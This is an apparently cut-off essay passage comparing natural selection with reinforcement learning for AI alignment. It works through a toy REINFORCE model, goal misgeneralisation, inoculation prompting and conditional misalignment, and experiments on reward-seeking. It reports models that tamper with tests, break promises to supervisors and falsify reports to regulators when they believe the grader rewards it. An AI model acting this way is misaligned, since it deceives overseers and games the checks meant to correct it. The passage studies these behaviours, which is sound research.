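We can test the commenter's claim by turning the two invented woods into two tasks for a tiny model. The model has two actions and a single weight, its preference for the first action. When the preference is zero, both actions are equally likely. In one task, the first action earns a reward of 0.6 and the second earns 0.4, like dark and light moths in the sooty wood. The other task swaps the rewards.

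If the preference is h, the first action has probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ʰ). The gradient of the log-probability is 1 − p when the first action comes up and −p when the second does, so at the start, when p = 0.5, it is +0.5 or −0.5. In the first task, drawing the first action changes the preference by 0.6 × 0.5 = +0.30, and drawing the second changes it by 0.4 × −0.5 = −0.20. (The program multiplies all these changes by α.) Each action comes up half the time, so the average change is +0.05. In the swapped task, the changes are +0.20 and −0.30, which average −0.05.

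Average reward starts at 0.5 in both tasks, reaches 0.58 when the probability of the better action reaches 90%, and then climbs towards 0.60. Someone who saw only these two reward curves could not tell which model had learned which action.

The baseline further clarifies the limits of the reward figure. The table shows what happens to the preference in the first task when both actions are still equally likely.

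| Baseline | Push if the first action comes up | Push if the second action comes up | Average push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.30 | −0.20 | +0.05 |
| 0.5 | +0.05 | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| 1 | −0.20 | +0.30 | +0.05 |

Subtracting a baseline changes each push but not the average. Half the time the subtraction removes b × 0.5 from the push, and half the time it adds the same amount back. The average stays the same for any policy because the probabilities always sum to one, so raising one lowers the others by the same total. This requires only that the baseline not depend on which action came up. Williams's proof covers every such baseline and gives no reason to prefer one, although he reported a general belief that comparing rewards with a running average works better. The middle row suggests why. With a baseline of 0.5, the model gets the same push whichever action it happens to sample.

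In the bottom row, both actions score below the baseline, so the update lowers the probability of whichever action the model took. The model still learns to prefer the first action because it gets the smaller penalty. The commenter's claim therefore needs the same correction as Sotala's fitness figures of 45 and 32.5. We need to know what the other action earns before we can treat a reward of 0.6 as a measure of strength.

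Adding 10 to every reward would raise the reward curve by 10 but leave the average updates unchanged, so the curve's height doesn't measure how strongly training pushes the model. The curve can also be high when the push is very weak. Once the first action has a probability of 99%, average reward is 0.598, close to its maximum, but the average push has fallen to 0.002, one twenty-fifth of its starting value.

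If someone swaps the rewards when the first action has a probability of 90%, average reward drops from 0.58 to 0.42 before any weight changes, just as mean survival dropped when someone cleaned the sooty wood. Without a baseline, nine draws in ten still strengthen the first action, because its reward of 0.4 is positive. The second action comes up only once in ten draws, but each time it weakens the first action enough to make the average update to the first action negative, at −0.018. The model shifts to the second action more slowly than it would if both actions had started out equally likely.

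The commenter went further and argued that a model learns mostly from information in the actions it took in training, rather than from the reward function. This is plausible for a large network, where each episode's reward is a single number but its gradient may have billions of entries. But it can't be true of the direction of learning in the two tasks. If the program draws each action ten times without updating in between, the pushes add up to +1.0 in one task and −1.0 in the other. The actions are identical, so the whole difference comes from the rewards.

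### Whether a model comes to pursue reward

Alex Turner gave the best-known version of this argument in work on AI alignment, which aims to get AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. He argued in 2022 that reward is not the optimisation target of the models that reinforcement learning produces. Suppose a developer rewards a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The computations active just before the reward mostly concern rubbish and bins, so the update strengthens those computations. The robot may later find out that a button controls the reward. But its training has strengthened getting rubbish into bins, and pressing the button would not help with that.

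Turner also answered the objection that training must select for reward-pursuing models because it selects for high reward. If a model earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training selects equally strongly for getting reward, reaching the goal and reaching red things. High scores therefore can't show which of these the model is pursuing. The same problem arose with the dark, camouflaged and fit moths.

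Turner and the commenter under Sotala's post both used the word "target", which can mean the target of the training procedure or of the model. Reward is arguably the target of the procedure, even if it acts as a multiplier in each update. Williams proved that the average REINFORCE update never points towards lower expected reward, and that it points in the direction of steepest increase when all weights share one step size. He described the learning system's objective as finding the weights with the highest expected reward.

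Turner's main claim was about the model. The formula doesn't require the model to represent reward or even to receive it as an input, and the program can discard the reward once it has changed the weights. *Two notions of a goal*, which discusses Turner's claim, distinguishes success metrics from the target states that an agent acts to bring about. After training ends, an agent still chooses actions but no longer learns from feedback, whereas people do both at once. De Font Reaulx describes a similar tension in theories of human motivation, where reward is supposed to be simple enough to serve as an innate learning signal and also to be what a person is trying to achieve.

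The main objection to Turner is about planning. REINFORCE is "model-free", which means that it strengthens actions that have already been rewarded, without predicting what other actions would lead to. Another commenter under Sotala's post thought that Turner had made a minor point about such methods and avoided the major issue. An agent that can predict the consequences of its actions can work out that an action will be rewarded before trying it. For instance, a model that has read about automated tests might infer that a test checks only the final number in an answer.

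REINFORCE can strengthen a policy of this kind without doing any planning itself. Suppose the two tasks alternate, and each comes with a note that correctly names the higher-scoring action. The model has two weights. One favours the first action regardless of the note, and the other favours the action named in the note. When the first action has the higher reward, the average update to each weight is +0.05. When the rewards are swapped, the average update is −0.05 for the first weight and +0.05 for the second. Over many tasks, the first weight stays near zero while the second keeps growing. Following the note gives a reward of 0.6 every time, while always choosing the first action gives 0.5 on average.

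The resulting model is not necessarily reward-seeking, which means acting on one's beliefs about what the grader rewards. If the note is a user's request, the same weight makes the model do what users ask. Telling the two apart would require a case in which following the request lowers the score.

Turner later conceded part of the objection. In 2022 he had assumed that a model would know nothing about reward early in its training, so the updates would have no thoughts about reward to strengthen. But language models learn what reward is from text before reinforcement learning begins. He now considers reward-pursuing models more likely than he did then, but still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not by itself produce a model that reliably puts the reward signal ahead of the task. The formula is compatible with either outcome because the update strengthens whatever computations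 led to the rewarded action, and experiments are needed to identify those computations.

### What selection and training have in common

The average push of +0.05 is also the covariance between reward and action. If we write 1 for the first action and 0 for the second, the average of reward times action is 0.3, and subtracting the average reward times the average action, 0.5 × 0.5, leaves 0.05. In the sooty wood, the covariance between relative fitness and dark colour was 0.1, twice as large only because relative fitness is each survival rate divided by the mean of 0.5.

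Frank generalises this likeness into what he calls the force-metric-bias law, in which every change in a trait or a weight has the form:

change = metric × force + bias + noise

The force is the slope of performance against the trait. In the sooty wood, relative fitness rises from 0.8 for light moths to 1.2 for dark ones, so the slope is 0.4. The metric rescales the force. In natural selection, the metric is the variance of the trait, which is 0.25 here, so the change is 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1. The bias covers changes that do not come directly from the force, such as the momentum that some training algorithms carry over from earlier steps.

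Frank moves from populations to single models by imagining a population whose members become more and more alike. As the spread shrinks, the slope across the population becomes the gradient at a single point. The variance also goes to zero, so something else has to rescale the gradient, and training algorithms differ mainly in how they do this. Ordinary gradient descent scales all directions equally. Newton's method, a procedure for finding the highest or lowest point of a curve, takes bigger steps where the curve bends less.

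The law shows that selection and training can share the same arithmetic, but not that they produce similar results. Like the Price equation, from which Frank derives it, the law is "not an empirical hypothesis", and it would apply equally to a population going extinct. So we can't infer from it whether evolved animals and trained models will generalise in the same way when conditions change.

### Where they differ

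A wood contains dark and light moths at the same time, and selection changes their shares, whereas a model has one set of weights that gives a probability to each action. This difference matters when the better option is rare. If 1% of the moths in the sooty wood are dark, about 1.5% will be dark in the next generation, because dark moths survive 1.5 times as often no matter how few there are. If the small model gives its better action a probability of 1%, the average push on its preference is 0.002, compared with 0.05 at the start of the example, because the model rarely draws the action and so rarely learns from it.

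The outcome is also harder to identify for a population. One commenter in the thread noted that evolution produces huge numbers of individuals in parallel, most of which fail, and argued that we should judge it by the few whose descendants populate the future. Developers who train a model by gradient descent care about the final weights. Comparing a typical human with a finished model would then mean comparing one sample from a large population with the end product of a search.

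Evolution and training also produce new variants differently. Mutations occur whether or not they would be useful, and selection can act on them only after they appear in living moths. The training program calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the probability of the drawn action, so a single episode can adjust all the weights in a coordinated way.

When the correct answer is known in advance, training can be more direct still. Suppose a model gives the label "cat" a probability of 1% for a picture of a cat. In supervised learning, which compares the model's output with a label supplied by people, the push on the preference for "cat" is 0.99. With REINFORCE and a reward of 1 for the right label, the average push is about 0.01, because the model is rewarded only when it outputs "cat". Evolution has no counterpart to the label, because nothing in a wood specifies the best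 wing colour before a moth has it.

*Two notions of a goal* raises a further doubt about using evolution to explain this distinction. Apart from a few innate ones, such as suckling, humans learn their target states from feedback during their lives. Natural selection changes genes, which help build a brain that then learns its goals, whereas reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. For similar reasons, a commenter under Sotala's post objected to calling evolution's criterion a "reward function", since the shared term makes the two processes look more alike without an argument that they are.

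### Whether training keeps its criterion constant

Sotala's case for optimism about AI depended on the claim that training keeps its criterion constant while evolution does not. One commenter doubted that this difference is real. At each step, training moves the weights in whichever direction reduces the error on the current batch of data, which sounds much like evolution favouring whichever traits are spreading in the current environment.

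Sotala has a good answer for classification with fixed labels. The labels stay the same even though the direction of the steps varies from batch to batch, so we can compare an early model and a late one by scoring them on the same pictures. The labels provide the fixed standard that Price wanted for fitness but could not find in Fisher's theorem.

A constant criterion doesn't necessarily make a model more likely to behave as intended when conditions change. Suppose the model with two weights is trained on a task where the first action always earns more reward and the note always names that action. "Choose the first action" and "choose the action in the note" then earn the same reward, and both weights get exactly the same update at every step. If someone later swaps the rewards and changes the note to match, the two weights cancel out and the model chooses each action half the time. The model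 trained on alternating tasks would follow the note and choose correctly, because only following the note earned the higher reward throughout its training.

### The AlphaGo exchange

The objective is less clearly constant in Go than in classification. The commenter who compared evolution to AlphaGo agreed that supervised learning typically has a constant objective, but thought reinforcement learning was the better comparison for evolution, especially when several programs learn by playing one another. In that setting, a tactic stops earning reward once the other programs can defend against it.

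This can reverse the update. Suppose, using invented figures, that the tactic wins 70% of games against networks that have not met it and 40% against those that have, while ordinary play wins 50% against both. If a network chooses each option half the time, the average push towards the tactic is +0.05 against the first group and −0.025 against the second. A win still earns 1 and a loss 0, but the change in opponents has altered the tactic's chance of winning. This violates the assumption in Williams's proof that the chance of each reward for a given action stays the same over time.

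Sotala had compared the toxin-making bacteria to a program rewarded first for winning and then for losing. He anticipated the objection that organisms, too, always succeed by reproducing and only their strategies vary. He replied that AlphaGo's rewards consistently shape its "mind" towards one goal, a winning board state, which AlphaGo can aim at directly. Evolution instead gave humans a mixture of motives, some directly related to reproduction, such as wanting surviving children, and others only indirectly related, such as wanting to make great art. He also thought that the usual argument from evolution contained a bait and switch. Humans don't have genetic fitness as their single explicit goal because their ancestors were not initially intelligent enough for such a goal to work, but developers could train an AI on one explicit goal from the beginning.

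The commenter was not persuaded that winning is more uniform than reproducing, since winning positions look very different depending on the opponent's tactics, just as survival does depending on the dangers in the environment. The commenter also predicted that AlphaGo has many separate drives for different situations in Go, rather than an abstract drive to win that it reasons about. They admitted that this would be hard to settle without better ways of examining what happens inside a network.

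Sotala answered that the winning positions are not so different from one another, since AlphaGo has more territory in all of them. He too expected a collection of separate drives, but thought training would still have shaped them all towards victory.

The commenter has the better argument about whether the criterion stays constant. Sotala compared a trait of the bacteria with the reward in Go, but the toxin corresponds to a tactic, and tactics in Go also stop working. Losing at Go corresponds to leaving fewer descendants than one's rivals, and the type that left fewer descendants did not spread at any stage of the toxin cycle.

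Sotala's other point, which is harder to dismiss, is that a Go network has access to the information that determines its reward. It receives the board as input, and anyone who knows the rules can work out from a finished board who has won, so training can strengthen computations that use this information. Bacteria and early humans could not observe how many copies of their genes there would be in later generations. Winning is therefore an easier goal for a Go network to acquire than genetic fitness was for humans, though this doesn't show that AlphaGo acquired that goal.

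Self-play also produces an extreme case of an uninformative reward curve. When a program plays against copies of itself, every game that isn't a draw has one winner and one loser, so average reward stays at 0.5 however strong the program becomes. Average clutch size likewise stayed the same in the birds whose rivals grew more aggressive as fast as they did.

### Changing tasks and graders

With language models, the criterion can change during training. A developer might use one grader to run tests on a model's code and another to rate its conversations, then notice that the second gives long answers higher scores and replace it with one that marks them down. For the weights that control length, this is the same as swapping the rewards of the two actions. "Long answers" correctly describes what training favoured only until the replacement.

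The formula uses only the graders' scores. Sotala could reply that the developer wanted good answers all along, but that wish isn't part of the formula. Sotala's claim that training keeps its criterion constant therefore holds for such a model only as far as the graders agree with one another and with the developer.

As with the notes, habits that suit only one grader tend to cancel out when the graders vary, while habits that do well under all of them keep getting stronger. These can include answering the question well, if every grader rewards it, and working out what the current grader rewards. Turner acknowledged in 2022 that training on a broad range of tasks might strengthen thinking about reward, because such thinking would be useful in all of them, while each task-specific skill would be useful in only a few.

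## Experiments that changed the environment or reversed the reward

Training scores can't distinguish between habits that earn the same reward, so researchers keep one part of the set-up fixed, change another, and check which description of the training target still predicts the model's behaviour.

### Coins, cheese and keys

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained neural networks to play simple video games from the pixels on the screen. In one game, CoinRun, the agent is rewarded only for reaching a coin, and it has to get past obstacles and enemies on the way. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The researchers then put the coin in random places without training the agent any further. The agent still dodged the enemies, but it usually ran past the coin to the end of the level.

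Goal misgeneralisation is the competent pursuit, in a new environment, of something that only coincided with the intended goal in training. It differs from a loss of capability, in which the agent gets stuck or dies. Langosco and colleagues distinguish the two by comparing how probable the agent's moves would be if it were pursuing some goal with how probable they would be if it were following a rule with no goal. In a test on a small grid, this method gave a 99.99% probability of goal pursuit for a policy that moved competently to the place where the goal used to be, and 7% for a policy that had memorised one route and got stuck when it started somewhere else.

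They found goal misgeneralisation in several games.

| Game | Training | Test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin at the right-hand end | Coin in a random place | Usually ran past the coin to the end |
| Maze with cheese | Cheese in the top right corner | Cheese in a random place | Went to the top right corner |
| Maze with coloured objects | Reward for reaching a yellow line | A yellow gem and a red line | Went to the gem in 89% of 102 runs |
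| Keys and chests | Reward for opening chests, with twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected every key before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless |

In CoinRun, "move right" resembles a trait description, "go to the coin" a relational description, and "get reward" a fitness description. All three fitted the agent's behavior in the training levels, but only "move right" still fitted once the coin was elsewhere. Reaching the coin was a cause of reward during training by Sober's counterfactual test, because an agent that ran to the right in a level with no coin would have earned nothing. A correct description of what training rewarded can therefore be a poor predictor of what the trained policy will do.

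The agent's weights were fixed during the test, so it could not change its habits, just as a dark moth cannot turn light in a clean wood. More training in changed conditions did change the agents. When the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much better at seeking it out. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicates the CoinRun result and reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. The cheese maze needed more variation, because the agent kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese could appear in quite a large region around it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) rebuilds this maze to test remedies.

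The CoinRun agent might have learned to "move right" or to "move to the wall", since either would explain its behaviour. Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable to tell the two apart. The agent reached the wall 114 times and ran through it every time, so "move right" was the better description.

The training method also used a critic, a part of the network that predicts future reward. The critic's predictions were highest when the agent was just in front of the wall, and the presence of a coin made no clear difference to them. So two parts of one network, both trained on reward from the coin, learned different substitutes for it.

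Success rates alone would have hidden much of this. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained in the standard way still got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, because an agent can pick up the coin in passing. The difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at staying alive.

### Training on the wrong reward

In offline reinforcement learning, a program learns from recordings and never tries out actions of its own. Each record consists of a situation, an action, the reward and the next situation. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) kept the recorded situations and actions but replaced the rewards with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the negatives of the true rewards.

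In the example with two actions, swapping the rewards reversed what the model learned. The offline experiments, which trained policies on recorded behavior, had very different results. In one task, a simulated hopping robot had to move forward as fast as possible without falling over. Policies trained on the wrong rewards often did better than the policies that had produced the recordings, and better than a policy trained only to copy them. In some cases they also did better than policies trained on the true reward.

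Li and colleagues attribute this to a combination of pessimistic algorithms and biased recordings. Many offline algorithms assume the worst about situations missing from the recordings, because the recordings can't show what would happen there. A recording of the hopping robot stops when the robot falls, so the long recordings are mostly the good ones.

For example, suppose the task lasts 100 steps, rewards lie between −1 and +1, and the algorithm counts every unrecorded step as −1.

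| Reward for each recorded step | Total if the robot stays up for 100 steps | Total if it falls after 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| True reward, +0.5 | +50 | −70 |
| Zero | 0 | −80 |
| Negated reward, −0.5 | −50 | −90 |

Staying up gives the higher total in every row. Under the negated reward, an algorithm that ignored the unrecorded steps would get −10 for falling early and −50 for staying up, so it would learn to fall.

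The researchers call this tendency to stay within recorded situations a survival instinct. They prove that, among behaviours that stay within the recorded data, a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm finds one that nearly maximises whatever reward it is given. If all of those behaviours are good, the choice of reward has little effect on how well the algorithm performs.

This explanation also predicts where the effect should disappear, and the researchers tested this by training about 16,000 agents with five algorithms. For a simulated running robot called the half-cheetah, every recording lasted 1,000 steps, so a recording's length did not indicate its quality. In most of the half-cheetah cases, wrong rewards did no better than copying. Wrong rewards also generally did worse than true ones when the recordings came from many different policies, because there were more ways to stay within the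 data. With recordings of experts, all five algorithms reached expert level under wrong rewards on two of the three movement tasks, because the only way to stay within the data was to do what the experts did.

"Maximising the reward" therefore did not predict what these policies did, and "staying within the recorded situations" predicted it much better. The results fit the claim, made in a comment on Sotala's post, that a model learns mostly from the actions in its training data, although in these experiments other policies had taken those actions.

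These results don't show that reward is unimportant in general. A model that learns by acting produces new data as its policy changes, so it isn't constrained by a fixed set of recordings. Li and colleagues note that such training is sensitive to errors in the reward. They also warn that, because of the bias, even the correct reward may not produce good behaviour if the recordings favour bad behaviour.

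### The same behaviour under different instructions

Inoculation prompting keeps the trained behaviour fixed and changes the instruction that comes with it. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on short maths questions whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters, and the model learned both habits. They then trained another copy with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" in front of every example, and tested it without the instruction. This copy almost never used Spanish but still often wrote in capitals. Training with an instruction to use capitals instead had the reverse effect.

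As with the picture of the cat, if the model gives an answer in Spanish a probability of 1%, that answer gets a push of 0.99. If the instruction raises the probability to 95%, the push falls to 0.05. The instruction doesn't make capitals any less unexpected, so their push stays large. Tan and colleagues suggest a similar mechanism, in which the instruction makes the trait less surprising and so reduces the pressure on the model to change its behaviour in general.

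They tested this by first training a small model to use Spanish when told "You are Bob" and capitals when told "You are Alice". In later training, "You are Bob" worked about as well as an explicit instruction to speak Spanish, although its words have nothing to do with language. "You are Alice" had a weaker effect, so the mechanism may not be the whole explanation.

The technique may help against emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave much more widely. Jan Betley and colleagues had earlier trained models to write insecure code without warning the user, and the models also praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in unrelated conversations. Tan and colleagues found that telling the model during training that it was a malicious assistant greatly reduced this wider misbehaviour once the instruction was removed, though the models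 still wrote insecure code. A similarly worded instruction that didn't mention flawed code had no such effect.

In a separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the intended task. They trained a model on code that passed the visible test but did not solve the problem. When the training instructions asked for such code, the model later solved more problems correctly and cheated less than a model trained without the request. Although every training example was a cheat, the model did better than before training with two of the four instructions.

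The other experiments covered a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews, agreement with users' wrong answers in maths, and abusive replies in online debates. In general, the instructions that most strongly produced the unwanted behaviour before training worked best, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 in four cases. In a fifth case, this method of choosing instructions failed because the untrained model didn't follow instructions.

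Small changes in wording could matter a lot. The instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced agreement with wrong answers, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" removed much of the benefit. Two of the six models also became more willing to misbehave when asked to. Early results suggested that the protection could weaken with longer training.

"Writes code that cheats" describes the training examples with or without the instruction, so it can't explain why the two models differ. "Does what the instruction asks" describes only the examples that included the request, and it predicts that the model will stop cheating when nobody asks it to. As with dark wings and dark bark, the feature's relation to its surroundings is more informative than the feature alone.

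Both papers tested only supervised training. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) extended the technique to reinforcement learning. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) cites the MacDiarmid study as evidence that Anthropic has used inoculation prompts in its production training, where automated checks determine the reward. MacDiarmid and colleagues also found that, after further training, a misaligned model could look well behaved in some contexts and still misbehave in others.

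### Limits found in 2026

Dubiński and colleagues showed that an inoculated model may misbehave again when a prompt merely resembles its training. They call this conditional misalignment and also found it with other remedies.

In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish and contained a poisonous ingredient. The rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers in the standard test for emergent misalignment. When the researchers changed a remark about being bored on a road trip to one about being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned.

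The effect was larger with insecure code. GPT-4o trained on 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversations gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time in the standard test. The rate rose to 22.3% when a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) required answers in a programming format. Training a model on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good behaviour did not reliably remove the problem either.

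In inoculated models, the original instruction brought back the wider misbehaviour, and so did harmless instructions of a similar form, including some with the opposite meaning. The models' learned behaviour is therefore better described as "misbehaves when the prompt resembles the training prompts", which predicts more of the results than the overly optimistic "misbehaves when someone permits it".

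Conditional misalignment was lower, but still present, when the model learned from its own outputs or when the training answers included reasoning. Reinforcement learning in production probably has both features, which gives some reason to expect less conditional misalignment there, although Dubiński and colleagues tested them only in supervised training.

*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) found the same weakness in a version whose instruction includes an invented word. On prompts like those used in training, the misalignment score was 0.21 without a cue and 0.51 when the system prompt mentioned a quarantine. On less familiar prompts, it rose from 0.17 to 0.37. Negating the original instruction often still produced misaligned behaviour, though the effect's strength varied widely between training runs.

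A prompt's resemblance to the training conditions may depend more on the model's internal processing than on the prompt's words. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compared the model's internal activity under different prompts. Prompts that brought the behaviour back more strongly tended to put the model into a state closer to its state during training. This similarity predicted the behaviour's return better than similarity of wording or meaning did. The study covered two behaviours in two sizes of one model family, and it is correlational, so the similarity may not cause the behaviour to return.

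A variant called stratified inoculation prompting can reduce the leakage. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) tested it with prompts that did not ask for the unwanted trait. The trait appeared less than with the standard method in all 36 comparisons, and the confidence interval for the difference excluded zero in 33.

### Teaching a model what its grader wants

None of these experiments separates a model that tries to do what users want from one that tries to please its grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) puts these two aims in conflict. The researchers work at OpenAI and at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. They measure reward-seeking by how much a model's behaviour changes when its beliefs about the grader change.

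Stating the grader's preference in the prompt sometimes reveals reward-seeking. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the same work, describes a case in which a user asked a model for a random odd number. Stray text in the prompt suggested that a grader rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4. But models can also recognise such a set-up as a test and choose the answer they think the testers want.

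The researchers therefore put the belief into the model's weights by training the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and academic papers, that described a world where the belief was true. The documents described what the grader rewarded but contained no examples of a model acting on it, so the model could not learn the behaviour by imitation.

Changing a single belief was not enough to show whose preferences a model was following. A model that learns that the grader likes a certain coding style may adopt it because it infers that users like the style too. In an early test, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from the documents that European Union law favoured a style, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style.

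To rule this out, they trained two copies of the model on opposite beliefs. In one, the grader prefers some feature and another party, such as the developer, prefers its opposite. In the other copy, their preferences are swapped. The grader gap is the difference in how often the feature appears:

grader gap = R(grader for, developer against) − R(grader against, developer for)

R is the rate of the feature in each copy. The gap would be 100 percentage points for a model that always followed the grader, −100 for one that always followed the developer, and zero for one that ignored both.

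### Broken promises

The researchers compared two checkpoints, which are saved versions of a model, from early and late in a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3. The run aimed at capabilities and included no safety training, so neither checkpoint was the released model. In a task that tested honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish its work. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

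| What the documents taught | Early checkpoint: promises broken | Late checkpoint: promises broken |
|---|---|---|
| The grader rewards finishing the task; the leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| The grader rewards honesty; the leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |
| Grader gap | 16 points | 78 points |

The late checkpoint usually broke its promise when it believed that the leadership wanted honesty, and usually kept it when it believed that the leadership wanted the task finished. "Breaks promises to finish tasks" fits only the first case, and "does what the developer wants" fits neither. "Does what it believes the grader rewards" predicts the usual behaviour in both.

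The late checkpoint had already broken its promise about 87% of the time before it learned from any of the documents, so teaching it that the grader rewards finishing the task changed little. Teaching it that the grader rewards honesty had a large effect. The early checkpoint broke its promise less often than before under both beliefs. Højmark and colleagues suspect that documents about honesty make promise-keeping more prominent, whichever party favours it.

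A second task pressured the model to falsify reports to a regulator. The gap was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

### Coding style and reward hackers

Safety considerations may directly affect honesty, so most of the experiments instead used neutral choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. The researchers compared the grader with users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. They included the law as a control because it has little relevance to a model writing code.

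They tested four checkpoints of o3 on 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, the gap in the grader's favour grew during training against each of the other three parties. When two of those three parties disagreed with each other, the gap between them stayed flat or changed comparatively little. This counts against the explanation that later checkpoints simply respond more to whatever the documents say. The increase in the grader's favour was strong on short programming problems and on the promise task, but the evidence was mixed on two other sets of tasks.

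Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, supplied two models that it had trained by rewarding code that passed tests. Both had learned to tamper with the tests. The average grader gap rose from 33 points in the original model to 86 in the reward hacker for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. Redwood's researchers independently had the impression that gpt-oss-120b had learned to reward hack more strongly. These figures are for one style feature on one set of short tasks. The gaps for the other features and tasks were also generally larger in the reward hackers, and the main exception was Kimi K2.5 on the promise task.

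A model can learn a particular cheat without learning to satisfy the grader in general, and a reward-seeking model need not cheat. But the invented documents never mentioned the cheats these models had learned. The larger gaps therefore suggest that training on reward hacking also made the models more responsive to the grader's preferences on unrelated matters such as coding style.

### How far to trust the grader gap

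Højmark and colleagues tested the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, which they had trained to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. If the gap is a valid measure, each version should favour the party it was trained to please. All three did on short programming problems. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader over users on average, though less than the original model did. The researchers point out that the original model already leaned towards the grader and that this version had learned its role least well.

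This is reasonable support for the method, but each of the three versions had learned its preference from a small set of examples. A preference that develops over a long reinforcement learning run may work differently. The reward hackers are a better test in this respect, because another organisation trained them with reinforcement learning.

The method could miss reward-seeking for several reasons. The models didn't always recall the invented facts during a task, even if they could state them when asked directly. The researchers also had to revise the documents and the training recipe many times before the method worked reliably. A gap near zero in a new model might therefore mean only that the documents had failed to change its beliefs. More capable models might also notice that someone had altered their beliefs and hide how they would otherwise act.

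Other weaknesses could exaggerate it. If the documents about the grader were more believable than those about users, a model could favour the grader for that reason alone. This would affect the size of the gap at any one checkpoint more than its growth between checkpoints, since every checkpoint learned from the same documents. Training on the documents might also change the model in ways unrelated to the belief, and the researchers did not check broadly for such effects.

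The evidence for growth during training comes from a single run of one model family, and mostly from short programming tasks. The definition also covers both a model that seeks the grader's approval for its own sake and one that seeks it to protect some other goal, and the experiments can't distinguish between them.

### Why some policies switch and others don't

When conditions changed, the CoinRun agent kept moving right, as it had in training. The late o3 checkpoint still did what it believed the grader rewarded, as it had in training, but its visible behaviour changed because its beliefs about the reward had changed.

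Part of the difference comes from what each system could represent. The CoinRun agent received only pixels, and nothing in its training levels rewarded distinguishing the coin from the right-hand end. A language model has already learned about graders from its training text, and training on varied tasks can strengthen its tendency to work out what the current grader rewards, just as alternating tasks strengthened the tendency to follow the note. Højmark and colleagues likewise expect reinforcement learning to encourage reward-seeking, because tracking the grader works under almost any reward. The o3 results fit this explanation, but the experiment did not vary the range of graders while keeping the rest of the training the same.

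Turner predicted that ordinary reinforcement learning will not by itself produce a model that reliably puts reward ahead of the task. The late checkpoint put reward first often enough to make this prediction doubtful for some tasks. Results on other tasks were mixed, so the prediction may still hold because the model did not put reward first reliably.

The difference affects how developers might correct a policy. Placing the coin randomly in a few training levels helped because an agent that always ran right lost reward in those levels. Højmark and colleagues argue that more varied training may not remove reward-seeking in the same way. A model that correctly predicts what the grader rewards will score well however much the tasks vary.

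## What follows for the comparison between human evolution and AI alignment

Before researchers could run experiments like the ones on o3, writers on AI risk often used human evolution as evidence. Evolution produced humans, who can understand the process that made them but mostly ignore the criterion it selected by. How much this should worry AI developers depends on what selection favoured in human ancestors and how much people still want those things.

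### The argument Sotala was answering

In one version of the comparison, "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" (2022), Yudkowsky argued that training an AI very hard on an exact criterion doesn't give it an internal goal that matches the criterion and lasts when conditions change. His evidence was that evolution optimised humans for inclusive genetic fitness, a simple, exact criterion that humans don't explicitly pursue. In his account, farming arrived about 40,000 years into a 50,000-year growth in human abilities and did not immediately break the link between what people did and what spread their genes. The link broke later, when new technology, including contraception, arrived very quickly by evolutionary standards.

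In the same year, Soares predicted a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities start to work far outside the conditions of its training but its alignment fails to carry over with them. Sotala quotes his comparison with apes in the discussion under *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*. Apes ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good, since they couldn't reason about their genes. Humans can reason about their genes, but they still don't eat or have sex for the sake of them. They invented condoms, and they would fight anyone who tried to replace their enjoyment of food with calculations about fitness. Soares made a similar point about sight in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022). He and Yudkowsky returned to the comparison with evolution in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

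In an earlier essay, *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky explained how such a gap could arise. An animal that can't foresee winter can't work out that eating fat now will help its young survive until spring. Instead, genes build a brain that finds fatty food rewarding, and the animal learns where to get it. The reward is tied closely to what the animal does but only distantly to reproduction. If food becomes plentiful all year, the taste for fat remains even though it no longer helps survival much.

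Sotala accepted much of this account of how drives arise, but disagreed with the claim that evolution had aimed at one thing and that people had then abandoned it.

### What people still want

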